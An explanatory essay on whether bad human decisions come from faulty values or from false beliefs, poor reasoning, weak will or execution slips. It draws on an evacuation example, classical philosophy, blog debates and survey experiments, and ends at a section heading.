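# Separating faulty values from faulty beliefs, reasoning and willpower in human decision-makers

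## The parts of a decision and the faults each can have

A person can decide badly by being wrong about the facts, drawing the wrong conclusion from facts they have right, failing to do what they have concluded they should do, doing something other than what they meant to do, or wanting the wrong things. Philosophers and economists have long tried to distinguish this last fault from the others, partly because it calls for a different remedy and partly because it attracts a different kind of blame. A parent who turns down a vaccine for a child may love the child as much as any other parent does but be wrong about the vaccine. Better information might help that parent, but a lecture on caring for one's children would not address the mistake.

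A person's values are the things they care about for their own sake, not as a means to something else. Complaints that voters are selfish or officials are callous are about values, but quite often some other fault would explain the same conduct. People disagree about how often. The strong view is that nearly all alleged failures of human values are really failures of belief, reasoning, willpower or execution, while the weak view is only that many of them are. Someone who held the strong view would expect to find almost nothing objectionable in what people want once they had their facts straight, reasoned well, stuck to their conclusions and carried them out accurately, whereas someone who held only the weak view would expect people to keep doing a good deal of harm knowingly.

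The question matters for AI systems meant to serve human values, because such a system learns what people value largely from what they choose and approve. If it takes their mistakes for values, it will reproduce them. The question also matters for how far people can safely supervise powerful AI, since humans, like AI systems, may behave badly in unfamiliar situations or under manipulation. Wei Dai calls these "human safety problems" and has asked for evidence of how large they are.

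### Where each fault sits

The standard model of choice under uncertainty gives a place to each of these faults. For every action a that is open to the person, work out

Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and pick the action with the highest total. P(o | a) is the probability the person gives to outcome o if they do a. U(o) is a number for how good or bad that outcome is by the person's own values. Nobody has to believe that people do this arithmetic in their heads. The formula is a way of laying out what a decision depends on, so that one can ask which part went wrong.

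A factual error is a fault in P, meaning that the person has a false or badly calibrated belief about how the world is or what an action will bring about. A reasoning error is a fault in the multiplying and comparing, or in the inference that took the person from their evidence to P. A bad inference often leads to a false belief, so a single mistake can be both a reasoning error and a factual error. The formula ends with a judgment that one action is best, but the person still has to act on that judgment. Someone who acts against their own judgment of what is best, or drops a resolution they still have reason to keep, shows weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia. A slip or lapse in carrying out the intended action is an execution error. Finally, a person can get every other part right and still do harm because of the numbers in U.

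Suppose an official has to decide one evening whether to evacuate a town below a swollen river. Evacuation would cost the official's own office 10 units. If the river floods, the residents lose 100 units if they are at home and, for simplicity, nothing if they have left. On the evidence, the probability of a flood is 0.2. Staying therefore has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, while leaving has a certain loss of 10, so evacuation is right. It would be right at any probability above 0.1. It is still the right decision if the river doesn't flood, because the official had to decide before knowing whether it would.

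Now take five officials in five such towns, none of whom gets the residents out.

| Fault | What the official does | How it comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Believes the probability of a flood is 0.05 | 0.05 × 100 = 5, less than 10, so no order |
| Reasoning error | Has the right figures, but reasons that the town will probably stay dry and evacuation would probably be a waste | The size of the loss drops out of the comparison, so no order |
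| Weakness of will | Judges evacuation best and keeps putting the order off | The roads are under water before the order goes out |
| Execution error | Gives the order at once and sends it to the wrong district | The wrong people leave |
| Fault in values | Counts the residents' losses at a fifth of their size | 0.2 × 20 = 4, less than 10, so no order |

A reporter who toured the five towns after a flood would find much the same scene in each. The residents of every town might well say that the official did not care about them, but they would be right in only one.

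The result in the last row depends on the 10 coming out of the official's own budget. If the residents bore the cost of leaving, this official would count that at a fifth as well, and an expected loss of 4 against a cost of 2 would favour evacuation. The fault is therefore in how much the official counts the residents relative to the office. An official who counted the residents' losses at 60 per cent would still evacuate them, because the expected loss (0.2 × 60 = 12) would exceed the cost of 10, and no one would notice the fault from the decision alone. Below 50 per cent, the expected loss would be less than 10 and the official would not evacuate them.

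### The correction test

One way to find out which kind of fault lies behind a bad decision is the correction test, which means working out what the person would choose with the same values but with true beliefs, sound reasoning, a firm will and accurate execution. The official who believed 0.05 would give the order if told the true figure, because 20 outweighs 10. The official with the faulty argument would give it after redoing the comparison with the size of the loss included. With a firmer will, the procrastinator would give it that evening, and the careless official would check the address. The official who discounts the residents would still leave them where they are, because that official already has the right probability, has done the sum correctly, and has acted on the result without delay or slip. The harmful or defective choices that would remain after the correction test are the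 residue, and the strong claim is in effect that the residue is close to empty in real life.

The test is appealing because a critic can use it without arguing about anybody's values. The procrastinator fails by their own judgment. The misinformed official wanted to save the town if the danger was great enough, and it was. To fault the discounting official, the critic needs a further premise that the formula doesn't contain, which is that the residents' losses ought to count in full. An official who sets U at 20 when it should be 100 follows the formula correctly by leaving people in the path of the water.

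Real people rarely have one fault at a time, though, and the test's results are easy to misread when faults combine. Suppose an official thinks the probability is 0.15 and counts the residents' losses at 60 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.15 × 60 = 9, just under 10, so the official does not evacuate. Correcting only the belief raises the figure to 12 and the official evacuates, so this failure drops out of the residue, and a supporter of the strong claim can classify it as a factual error. But correcting only the values would also have led to evacuation, since 0.15 × 100 = 15. Neither fault alone would have prevented the evacuation. The correction test attributes a failure to values only when correcting nothing else would fix it, so a small residue is compatible with a great deal of mild indifference that does harm whenever it combines with another mistake.

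Correcting one fault can also make conduct worse. An official who gives the residents a fifth of their proper weight but believes, out of alarm, that the probability is 0.6 will evacuate, because 0.6 × 20 = 12. If the official learns the correct probability, the total falls to 4 and the official no longer evacuates, because the false belief had offset the faulty values. Anyone who wants to measure the residue therefore has to examine some decisions that went well, not just disasters.

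### Socrates, Aristotle and Hume

The distinctions and the strong claim are both much older than the formula. In Plato's *Protagoras* (in the 1924 translation), Socrates considers the common opinion that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He argues that this opinion is incoherent. He first gets his listeners to agree that when people call a pleasure bad, they mean only that it later brings disease or poverty, and so ends in pain or deprives them of greater pleasures. When they call surgery or hard training good, they mean that it leads to health and similar benefits, and so eventually to pleasure or relief from pain. Pleasure is then the only good and pain the only evil. But if "pleasure" and "good" name the same thing, one can replace the other, and the common opinion becomes the claim that a man does evil, knowing it to be evil, because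 the good overcame him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this. The claim makes sense only if it means that the man accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, and so misjudged the quantities.

Socrates also explains how people misjudge pleasures and pains. He suggests that these, like objects, seem larger when they are near, and that an art of measurement that corrects for distance would save us from the error. Plato has him conclude that yielding to pleasure is ignorance and that "no one willingly goes after evil". He then applies the same argument to courage. Cowards refuse to go to war because they do not know what is really dreadful, so cowardice too is a kind of ignorance.

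On this account, the procrastinating official cannot exist as described. An official who put off the order must have misjudged, overestimating the unpleasantness of giving it tonight because it was near and underestimating the flood because it was some hours off. Weakness of will becomes a mistake of measurement, and once vices like cowardice are explained the same way, hardly any faults remain that are not misjudgments.

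But the argument depends heavily on the premise that pleasure is the only good. Protagoras is reluctant to grant this when Socrates first raises it, and Socrates tells his listeners that they may still take it back if they can name some other good. If there is another good, the substitution fails, because a person could be overcome by pleasure and lose that other good without measuring anything wrongly. The discounting official raises a second difficulty. In most of Socrates' cases (food, drink, illness, poverty), the pleasures and pains belong to the person choosing, but the flood will hurt other people. An official could measure all their future pains perfectly and still give them little weight. Scholars disagree about how much of this Plato believed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* list three contributions to that debate since 2014. Modern philosophers,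 including R. M. Hare, have also defended the denial of weakness. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Weakness of Will* (2008), sets Hare's case against Donald Davidson's reply.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle kept Socrates' word "ignorance" but distinguished two kinds. In Book III he agrees that every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do, but says people blame him for that ignorance. They pity and pardon ignorance of particulars, meaning the circumstances of the act and the people and things it affects. Some of his examples are factual errors, as when Merope took her own son for an enemy, or when someone gives a man a draught to save him and kills him with it. But his list also includes a man who let off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, and people who say that a word slipped out as they were talking. Those look much more like execution errors. Aristotle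 did not need to separate the two types of error, because he was asking what excuses a person, and both do.

For Aristotle, ignorance of the facts makes an act involuntary only if the person is pained on finding out what they have done. If they feel no pain, he calls the act "not voluntary" instead. Suppose the official who put the danger at 0.05 learns that it was really four times as great. If the official is horrified, the false belief was probably the only fault. If the official is indifferent, we may suspect that they also cared little about the residents and would have made the same decision with a true belief. Regret is thus a rough correction test that can be applied after the fact, though a poor one when the person has an audience, because regret is easy to fake. Aristotle also distinguishes ignorance that causes an act from ignorance that only accompanies it. A man who is drunk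 or in a rage does not know what he is doing, but the cause of his act is the drink or the rage.

Aristotle discusses weakness of will in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. His "incontinent" man gives way to pleasure against his own judgment. Socrates held that no one does this, a view Aristotle says "plainly contradicts the observed facts", since before the temptation arrives, such a man does not think he ought to give in. The self-indulgent man, by contrast, pursues the pleasure of the moment because he thinks he should. The two may eat and drink exactly the same amount, but only the incontinent man acts against his choice and regrets it afterwards. Aristotle adds that vice is unconscious of itself. He compares the weak man to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to a city that uses its wicked laws. Although both the procrastinator's town and the discounting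 official's town flood, the two officials differ much as Aristotle's two men do.

Aristotle insists on the difference but then qualifies the sense in which the weak man knows that he is doing wrong. The man may have the knowledge without using it, like someone asleep or drunk. Saying the right things while he reaches for the dish proves little, because drunk men can recite the verses of Empedocles. Or he may hold the general rule but lose sight of the particular fact that brings this case under it. An official might be sure that one evacuates when the expected loss exceeds the cost but, tired in the evening, never quite bring to mind that tonight is such a night. Aristotle admits that Socrates' position "actually seems to result", at least for that kind of knowledge. If so, the procrastinator's trouble is partly one of belief, and the line between weakness and factual error is less sharp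 than it looks in the table of officials.

Aristotle also considers which of the two men is easier to reform. He thinks it is the weak man, who still has the right end in view. The self-indulgent man has lost it, and argument does not teach people their ends any more than it teaches mathematicians their starting assumptions. People get the right ends from good natural disposition or good habits. The argument for the opposite view is that the self-indulgent man acts on a conviction and might be talked out of it, whereas the weak man is already convinced and still acts wrongly. Aristotle illustrates this argument with the proverb "When water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" If his own view is right, a briefing will not help the discounting official, and holding values fixed while correcting the rest fairly describes what information can do. If he is wrong, and argument can change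 ends, some of the faults that remain after that correction might be corrected in the same way as ordinary mistakes.

Aristotle also notices that a firm will is not always an improvement. In Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to tell a lie, but Neoptolemus cannot go through with it. Aristotle praises him even though he fails to keep to his resolution. An official who wrongly concluded that the town should stay put, then gave way to nerves and evacuated it, would also have done the right thing by abandoning a resolution. The correction test therefore has to repair all four faults together, because strengthening the will of someone whose beliefs are still false may only make them carry out the wrong plan.

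David Hume came closest to stating the test itself in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argues that a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, does not represent anything and so cannot be false, any more than thirst can. A passion can therefore be unreasonable only through a judgment that goes with it. It may rest on a false supposition, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or the person may choose means that are insufficient for the end because they are mistaken about causes and effects. Where neither holds, Hume says, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. His notorious conclusion is that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

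Hume's two exceptions can be used as a procedure. He desires a fruit because he thinks it will taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." Likewise, when he wills an action only as a means and then learns that it will not bring about the end, he becomes indifferent to it. In each case, one corrects the judgment, leaves the underlying desire alone, and sees whether the choice changes. If the person drops the choice, the fault was in the judgment; otherwise, reason gives no further grounds for criticizing it. This is the correction test with only two of its four corrections. The economist John Harsanyi draws a related distinction between actual and informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, and he compares his account with Hume's model of motivation.

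Hume's second exception, for choosing the wrong means to an end, can cover the official with the faulty argument, but none of his exceptions covers the procrastinator. Hume holds that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". He observes that people often knowingly act against their interest, and says that what we call strength of mind is the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent ones. In a procrastinator a violent passion has prevailed, which Hume does not count as an error. On his version of the test, then, the procrastinator would be left in the residue with the official who discounts the residents. Removing the procrastinator from it requires adding a firm will to the list of corrections. That relies on a reasonable assumption that Hume did not make, that a person's considered judgment reflects their values better than the impulse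 that overrode it.

Hume supplied the test but opposed the strong claim. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he returns to the example of the fruit. One error is to think, from a distance, that the fruit is delicious when it is not. Another is to choose the wrong way of reaching it, "nor is there any third one". Hume calls such mistakes of fact "commonly very innocent" and says that people who make them are more to be pitied than blamed. He thinks it absurd to suggest that these errors are the source of all immorality, because no one regards them as defects of character, which is what "vice" means. He also anticipates a reply in the spirit of Socrates and Aristotle, that the wicked are mistaken about right and wrong. He answers that such a mistake presupposes that right and wrong already exist, so it cannot be the origin of immorality.

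Hume's conclusion is about what makes a choice vicious, so one can accept it and still think vicious choices are rare. He would have attributed the discounting official's decision to character, but his argument does not show whether most people who leave towns to flood are like that official or like someone reaching for a bad fruit.

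## False beliefs that look like bad values

The official who underestimated the flood gave full weight to the residents' losses but still left their town to flood. More extreme false beliefs can lead people with ordinary values to do much worse things, because a large enough error in estimating a probability can outweigh almost any value. Suppose someone counts all human lives equally but believes that killing 3,000 people would have a one per cent chance of saving a million others. The expected number of lives saved is 10,000, so by that calculation the killing is worth it. An observer who saw only the killing would conclude that the person cared nothing for human life.

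The obvious way to find out whether a false belief was responsible for a decision is to apply the correction test to that belief alone. *Four Types of Disagreement*, an online essay, gives the example of Alice, a vegetarian, and Bob, who eats meat because he believes that animals aren't sentient. If Bob became convinced that they are and gave up meat, he and Alice would have disagreed only about a fact. But if he accepted that animals are sentient and replied that human convenience outweighs their suffering, he and Alice would differ in their values, and no discovery about animal minds would settle the disagreement. The essay suggests that people often present a difference in values as a factual one because they are more comfortable arguing about something objective. Bob's stated reason for eating meat is therefore weak evidence of his real reason, which others can't learn until he changes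 his mind about sentience.

### The hijackers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues in *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?* (2007) that people are far too quick to attribute terrible acts to terrible character. He describes correspondence bias, the tendency to infer someone's disposition from their behaviour and overlook their situation, and thinks it gets worse when the behaviour offends us, so that we "hypothesize mutants". He objects that monstrous dispositions are rare, which makes any explanation that needs one less likely from the outset. We should first ask what the person might have believed that would make the act less bizarre.

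His example is the nineteen men who hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001. He ridicules the idea that they saw the United States as a beacon of freedom and were born hating freedom. He says they died for what they believed was right, and might have become police officers if they had grown up somewhere else. He adds that none of this justifies them or means that the passengers of United Flight 93 should have stood aside.

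Yudkowsky argues partly from the observation that everyone is the hero of their own story. That is probably true of most people, but it is weak evidence about their values. Someone with appalling values would also see themselves as the hero, because they would judge themselves by those values. Aristotle made much the same point when he said that vice is unconscious of itself. A hijacker's clear conscience suggests that he was not acting against his own judgment, but it doesn't show whether that judgment came from false beliefs or from indifference to the people on the plane.

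The argument from probability is better, though it also has a gap. If a million people shared the hijackers' beliefs about God and America and only nineteen of them hijacked planes, those beliefs don't explain why these nineteen acted and the others didn't. The nineteen might have had different values, or they might just have met a recruiter. In Yudkowsky's favour, beliefs spread from person to person, so a whole group could easily come to share a strange one, whereas assembling nineteen unusually callous men would take some luck or careful selection. He also accepts that an accurate view of an enemy's mind will occasionally be horrifying, as with true psychopaths or people whose beliefs have destroyed their sanity.

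In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the hijackers' beliefs in detail, which Yudkowsky does not. Alexander says it is quite possible that the hijackers' values did not differ from his own at all, and he explains the attack by adding one belief at a time.

The first belief is that Wahhabi Islam is literally true. Alexander says that if he believed this, he might be quite worried about the sinful, atheist West. This belief is factual because it is about what exists, although getting from "God commands this" to "I should do it" also requires caring about what God commands. The second belief is that Western ways are destroying the religion and that the religion encodes a uniquely beneficial way of life. Alexander counts both parts as factual, but "beneficial" depends partly on what one counts as a benefit. Two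 people could agree on every effect of a strict religious code and still disagree about whether it was good for anyone.

The third belief Alexander attributes to the hijackers, and the most clearly factual, is that a sufficiently spectacular attack would cause people around the world to rise up against Western oppression. Someone who believed this might sacrifice himself for the greater good, as in the arithmetic about the million lives. But many people who accepted all three beliefs would still refuse to fly a plane full of passengers into a building, so Alexander needs a fourth to explain why the hijackers didn't refuse. He supposes they thought "complicated Platonic contracts of cooperation and nonviolence" don't work, which he calls only "sort of a factual belief".

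This last step is the weak one, since it assumes that ordinary people refrain from killing because of their beliefs about what works. That may be true of some people. Others think killing innocent people is wrong even when it would work, and learning that nonviolence is useless would not change their minds. If most people are like that, a hijacker who needed only to be convinced that restraint was useless already had different values from most people.

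Alexander doesn't claim to know that his reconstruction is right, and he lists value differences that would explain the attack equally well. The hijackers may have thought American lives worthless, or that striking a blow for their homeland was good in itself, or that anything done in God's name is permissible. "I have no idea how many of these are true," he writes. His case shows that false beliefs could explain even an act this extreme, not that they do. To choose between the explanations, we would want to know what a hijacker would have done if someone had convinced him the day before that no uprising would follow. He would have gone home if he was attacking for the sake of the uprising, but boarded the plane anyway if he thought the blow worth striking for its own sake. We can't ask the hijackers, so the nearest substitute is Aristotle's test of regret, which here means asking whether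 planners who lived to see that the world did not rise up regretted the attack.

### Ozy's objection and Alexander's concession

Alexander was responding to Ozy Brennan, a blogger who had argued that left and right in America don't want the same things. In the passage Alexander quotes, which he says he has edited liberally, Ozy writes that conservatives will sacrifice justice, equality and happiness to defer to unjust authority or interfere with sex lives they find gross. By Ozy's values, "about half the country is evil", and the sensible response is to shame the expression of conservative values and bring up children without them. If Ozy is right, better information won't do much to reconcile the two sides.

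Some people oppose foreign aid because they think it props up corrupt governments, and evidence might change their minds. Others oppose it on the principle that a country should look after its own citizens, which seems to support Ozy's view. Alexander replies that hardly anyone applies such principles consistently. Among people who say that all human beings count equally, he has never heard anyone seriously propose moving most of the Medicaid budget from poor Americans to clinics in Africa, where the money would go further. He also heard no nativists complain when the American government helped Japan after the 2011 tsunami.

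He thinks people start with a mixture of inclinations and derive a principle from whichever ones they notice. He imagines two men who care more about their wives than about strangers and also give a little money to Africa. One treats his feeling for his wife as noise and concludes that we must help everyone equally. The other ignores his donation and concludes that we must care most for those closest to us. If they argued, they would seem to have fundamentally different values, yet they might behave identically. This is a good reason for anyone trying to work out U to distrust people's stated principles.

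Alexander's argument gives less support to the view that moral failures are mostly factual errors. In the hijacker case, he suggests that an apparent difference in values might be a difference in belief. In the foreign aid case, he accepts that people's values do differ, but says that they differ by degrees, roughly along a bell curve, and can shift. He notes that about half of the liberals who now find opposition to immigration incomprehensible opposed it themselves ten years earlier. He thinks they switched because it became mildly convenient and they had instincts on both sides to draw on, not because they learned something that changed their minds. They didn't correct an error, and values that shift with political convenience could do a lot of harm without anyone being misinformed.

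Alexander also admits that a few of his disagreements do seem to be about fundamental values. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political and social question, but she thought it good, perhaps even obligatory, to create extra happy people, and he did not. Her view can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a much smaller and happier one. They debated it about a dozen times and came to understand each other better, but got no closer to agreement. Alexander also disagrees with other environmentalists about biodiversity. He likes nature, but he would let half of all species go extinct in exchange for something useful, provided that they were obscure snails or sponges nobody cared about. This horrifies other environmentalists, including some who agree with him on every issue that people vote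 on.

He takes comfort from the fact that these differences don't follow party lines. He says he may share his values with the hijackers and certainly doesn't share all of them with his girlfriend, so he asks how much such differences can matter. One answer is that they haven't mattered because neither he nor his girlfriend was in a position to decide how many people should exist. A difference in U has no effect until someone faces a choice that depends on it. For example, an official who counted the residents at 60 per cent would still have evacuated the town.

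Ozy returned to the question with less confidence in *On The Convergence of Human Ethics At Reflective Equilibrium* (2022). Ozy defines reflective equilibrium as what a person would believe about ethics if they had all the relevant information, unlimited time, a calm mind and consistent beliefs. Ozy would like to think that nearly everyone would then agree, but can't see how to rule out a sincere Nazi who enjoys domination. The usual argument against such a person is that he wouldn't choose a Nazi society if he might be one of its victims. But Ozy sees no contradiction if he replies that he values both oppressing people and not being oppressed, and wants a society that gives him both.

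Ozy is more troubled by a living example, the political commentator Richard Hanania, who had written that he cared more about pronouns than about genocide. Ozy first thought he must not have read enough about atrocities. But Hanania is well informed and had thought carefully about his own motives, so it seemed presumptuous to Ozy to insist that he would change his mind if he knew more. Hanania replied in the comments that Ozy had given too little weight to his libertarian views on policy, and that he was mostly happy to live and let live. He also thought that few people would want blue hair at reflective equilibrium. Each of them expected ideal reflection to bring most people closer to their own view, and Ozy reaches no firm conclusion.

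Even if everyone did converge at Ozy's equilibrium, that wouldn't show that they had shared values all along, because the equilibrium also includes perfect empathy, a complete understanding of every person. Gaining that empathy involves more than correcting beliefs. An official who discounts the residents' losses might stop doing so after gaining it, but the most natural description of that change is that the official's values improved.

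### Whether everything is a factual dispute

A more recent blog post, *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, criticises Alexander for conceding too much. It argues that what he describes as points on a continuum of values are mostly different beliefs about the world. Before the United States struck Iran, a YouGov poll found only 23 per cent of Republicans in favour of a strike, while a CNN poll found only 27 per cent opposed. The CNN question was conditional on a fact about Iran's pursuit of a nuclear weapon. The author infers that most Republicans had no fixed view about foreign wars and wanted to know whether Iran was building a bomb. The nativist who approves of disaster relief might likewise have many conditions in mind, such as that the aid won't be stolen and that there is no better use for it at home.

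The two polls are suggestive, but they aren't an experiment. Different firms asked different people different questions, and 23 per cent in favour and 27 per cent opposed both leave room for many who were undecided. The post also mentions polls by CNN and the *Washington Post* in which 47 per cent of respondents were against bombing Iran regardless. Its author supposes that they expected another Iraq or distrusted the intelligence. They may have, but some may also have thought it wrong to bomb a country that had not attacked first, and we can't tell from the polls who had which reason.

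The economist Robin Hanson also argues, in *Why Argue Values?*, that people who argue about values must be disagreeing about facts. They offer each other reasons and are indignant when the reasons don't persuade, which would make no sense if they merely had different tastes, like someone who prefers chocolate and someone who prefers strawberry. But Hanson counts as a fact anything that can be correct or incorrect, including what a person's true values are. By that definition, two people who argue over whether one of them really cares about foreigners are having a factual dispute about U, so Hanson's argument can't be used to show that the fault lies in P.

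Alexander suggests in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), a follow-up to an earlier post, that beliefs can turn into values over time. Before antibiotics, syphilis was common and often fatal, and a person with many sexual partners endangered the next one. Few people could have explained the risk, but they could feel disgust, and societies developed an idea of sexual "purity" around it. Some people came to value purity for its own sake. They now know as much about disease as anyone else, and telling them that condoms work does not change their view. He gives a similar account of punishment, which began as a deterrent but which some people now want even where it deters nobody.

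On this account, changing the belief to see whether the judgment changes can give different results at different times. A medieval villager who learned about condoms might have softened the judgment, while a modern traditionalist who has always known about them does not. Alexander thinks this account makes such values easier to understand, since nearly everyone has some of the same instinct. He says he would be uneasy about touching HIV-infected blood even though he knows it couldn't infect him. If a value started as a mistaken or outdated belief and no longer depends on it, correcting the belief won't change the value.

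### Judging the same act under different beliefs

*Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (Edward Ragsdale, 2003) recounts a 1939 argument by the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker against inferring from the variety of moral codes that people have fundamentally different moral values. The inference works only if the people who disagree are judging the same act. Duncker thought that they usually are not, because the act has a different meaning for each of them.

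Duncker's example is lending at interest, which people in biblical times condemned as the sin of usury and almost everyone accepts today. He pointed out that loans used to go mainly to people in desperate need, so charging interest meant exploiting them. Under capitalism, borrowers use loans to make a profit, so it seems fair for the lender to share it. Both societies could condemn exploitation and approve of sharing profits. Ragsdale extends the argument to abortion, where opponents generally regard the fetus as fully human and supporters generally don't.

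The psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a survey in which respondents rank words such as "equality" by importance, and he assumed that the words meant the same thing to everyone. In a 1985 study, Ragsdale asked respondents to explain the values they had ranked, and found that meaning tended to vary with rank. For example, a person who ranked equality first meant something very different by it than a person who ranked it last.

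That is a useful warning about surveys, but it doesn't show whether the dislike or the description came first. A person who dislikes equality for other reasons may well describe it unflatteringly, for example as enforced sameness. "Meaning" is also a looser idea than belief. Whether a loan goes to a starving farmer or a shipping company is a fact, but "exploitation" already contains a judgment, and so, for many people, does "fully human". If any difference in judgment counts as evidence of a difference in meaning, then no observation could reveal a fundamental difference in values, and nobody could test Duncker's hypothesis.

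Cecilia Wainryb came closer to a test in 1991, in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*. She interviewed children and young adults about acts whose rightness plausibly depends on a matter of fact, which she called an informational assumption. For instance, whether people think a parent may spank a child may depend on whether they think spanking teaches the child anything. She then asked the participants to judge the acts on the opposite assumption, and many changed their verdict. For those participants at least, much of the disagreement over spanking was about its effects. The method is limited because supposing something during an interview is not the same as believing it.

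The best-known illustration of that problem is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The story is written to exclude every harm, but many readers condemn the act anyway. *Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* recounts how the story became a standard example in debates about reason and passion, because it seemed to vindicate Hume's view that people don't deduce their moral judgments from general beliefs about harm. But some readers may still condemn the pair because they don't believe the act could end so well. If so, their judgment may still rest on a belief about harm, and it isn't evidence that they hold a value unconnected with harm.

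A judgment can also change in response to a fact for the wrong sort of reason. In six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) described behaviours as common (80 per cent of people did them) or uncommon (20 per cent). The behaviours involved fairness, harm, convention or preference. Participants' beliefs were measured before and after, and they updated their views about what people ought to do. But the number of people who do something is not, in itself, a fact about whether it hurts anyone. Participants may have reasoned that a common practice is probably harmless, which would be a change in belief about consequences, or they may have wanted to fit in.

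### Correcting what people believe

Field and survey experiments avoid some of these difficulties because they start from errors that people really make. One was run in Saudi Arabia, where few married women worked outside the home, which could easily have been attributed to their husbands' values. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh for their private opinion, and 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most of the 500 underestimated how many of the others agreed.

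The researchers then told half of the men how the others in their session had really answered. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16.2 per cent of the men who were told reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8 per cent of the rest, and 5.8 per cent reported that their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1.1 per cent.

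So part of what looked like opposition to women's work was a mistaken belief about what the neighbours thought. The men's values still played a part, since the mistake could only hold them back if they cared about other men's opinions, but they could act differently without changing their view of women. Most of the men whose belief was corrected still chose the gift card. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, and some of the men may have approved of women working in general more than they approved of their own wives working.

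Immigration is a harder case. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants there are, and those with higher estimates tend to view immigrants less favourably, which suggests that learning the correct number might make them friendlier. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin tested this in seven survey experiments over eleven years, reported in 2019 in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*. Participants who received the correct figure lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

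Those attitudes may rest on factual beliefs as well as values. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (2020), Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal gave half of their American participants five statistics about how many immigrants there are and what they are like, including how many are unemployed or in prison. Those participants became more favourable to legal immigrants. Most of the change came from Republicans and others who had been more negative to begin with, and in a second experiment it was still there a month later. They also analysed a large survey experiment in several countries and found, as Hopkins and his colleagues had, that information about numbers alone was not enough. Apparently people who disliked immigration cared less about how many immigrants there were than about whether they worked and obeyed the law.

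A much larger American study of 32,059 people, published in 2024 by Jan Voelkel and colleagues, compared 25 treatments meant to reduce hostility between the parties and support for undemocratic practices. Correcting people's mistaken ideas about what their opponents believed was among the best ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices, so some of that support seems to have been defensive. The treatments that most reduced dislike of the other party instead introduced a sympathetic person from the other side or appealed to an identity that both sides shared. These treatments may have worked by changing beliefs about opponents, but they look at least as much like attempts to change feelings.

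### When the belief changes and the attitude does not

If an attitude shifts after a false belief is corrected, that is fairly good but not perfect evidence that the belief was supporting it. In *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, a 2023 review of economics experiments that give participants information, Ingar Haaland, Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart discuss the risk that participants give the answer they think the experimenter wants. This is a bigger worry when participants are asked how they feel about immigrants than when their choice means giving up a gift card.

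If correcting a false belief doesn't change an attitude, the result is much harder to interpret. Sometimes the correction is too small to change the decision. An official who gives the residents full weight and learns that the probability of a flood is 0.08 instead of 0.05 still won't evacuate, because the expected loss is 0.08 × 100 = 8 and evacuating costs 10. An official who gives the residents a fifth of that weight won't evacuate either. The first official's values are fine, but an experimenter who recorded only the two decisions could not tell the officials apart.

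A person can be appalled by inequality and still oppose a tax to reduce it because they think officials will waste the money. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave Americans information about inequality. The participants became much more concerned about it but barely changed their minds about taxes and transfers, partly because they didn't trust the government. The estate tax was an exception. Support for it roughly doubled when participants learned how few estates pay it, presumably because many had thought it would fall on people like themselves.

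Other participants don't believe the correction. Hopkins and his colleagues asked for participants' estimates again afterwards, which identifies those who reject the figure outright, but a participant can repeat a number without relying on it for anything. *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?* gives the example of an opponent of the Iran strike who remembers the false claims about Saddam Hussein's weapons and dismisses the whole subject as propaganda. This distrust may be quite reasonable. An experimenter could attribute the opposition to values only after addressing the distrust and every other belief that might support the opposition, which no experiment of this kind has come close to doing.

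The same author blames most failures of persuasion on bias, but then questions whether bias is distinct from values. People adopt a worldview, commit to it in public, and find it hard to reconsider. If something keeps them from taking in new facts, the author asks, "what do we call that thing if not 'value'?" Someone who keeps a false belief to avoid losing friends is wrong about a fact, but because of something they want.

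## False beliefs produced by what people want

The official who put the probability of a flood at 0.05 made a factual error, but this is a weaker defence if the official had a reason to want a low figure. An official who would hate to pay for an evacuation might leave the engineers' report on the river unopened. Another might read the report and find fault with methods they would have accepted if it had predicted no flood. A third might read it and later remember only the reassuring page. All three could truthfully say they didn't think the town was in much danger, but the residents could fairly reply that officials who cared more about them would have recognised the danger.

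So a false belief does little to excuse a person's values if those values produced it. If this happens often, values are partly responsible for many of the failures that the strong claim explains by factual error.

### Choosing not to know

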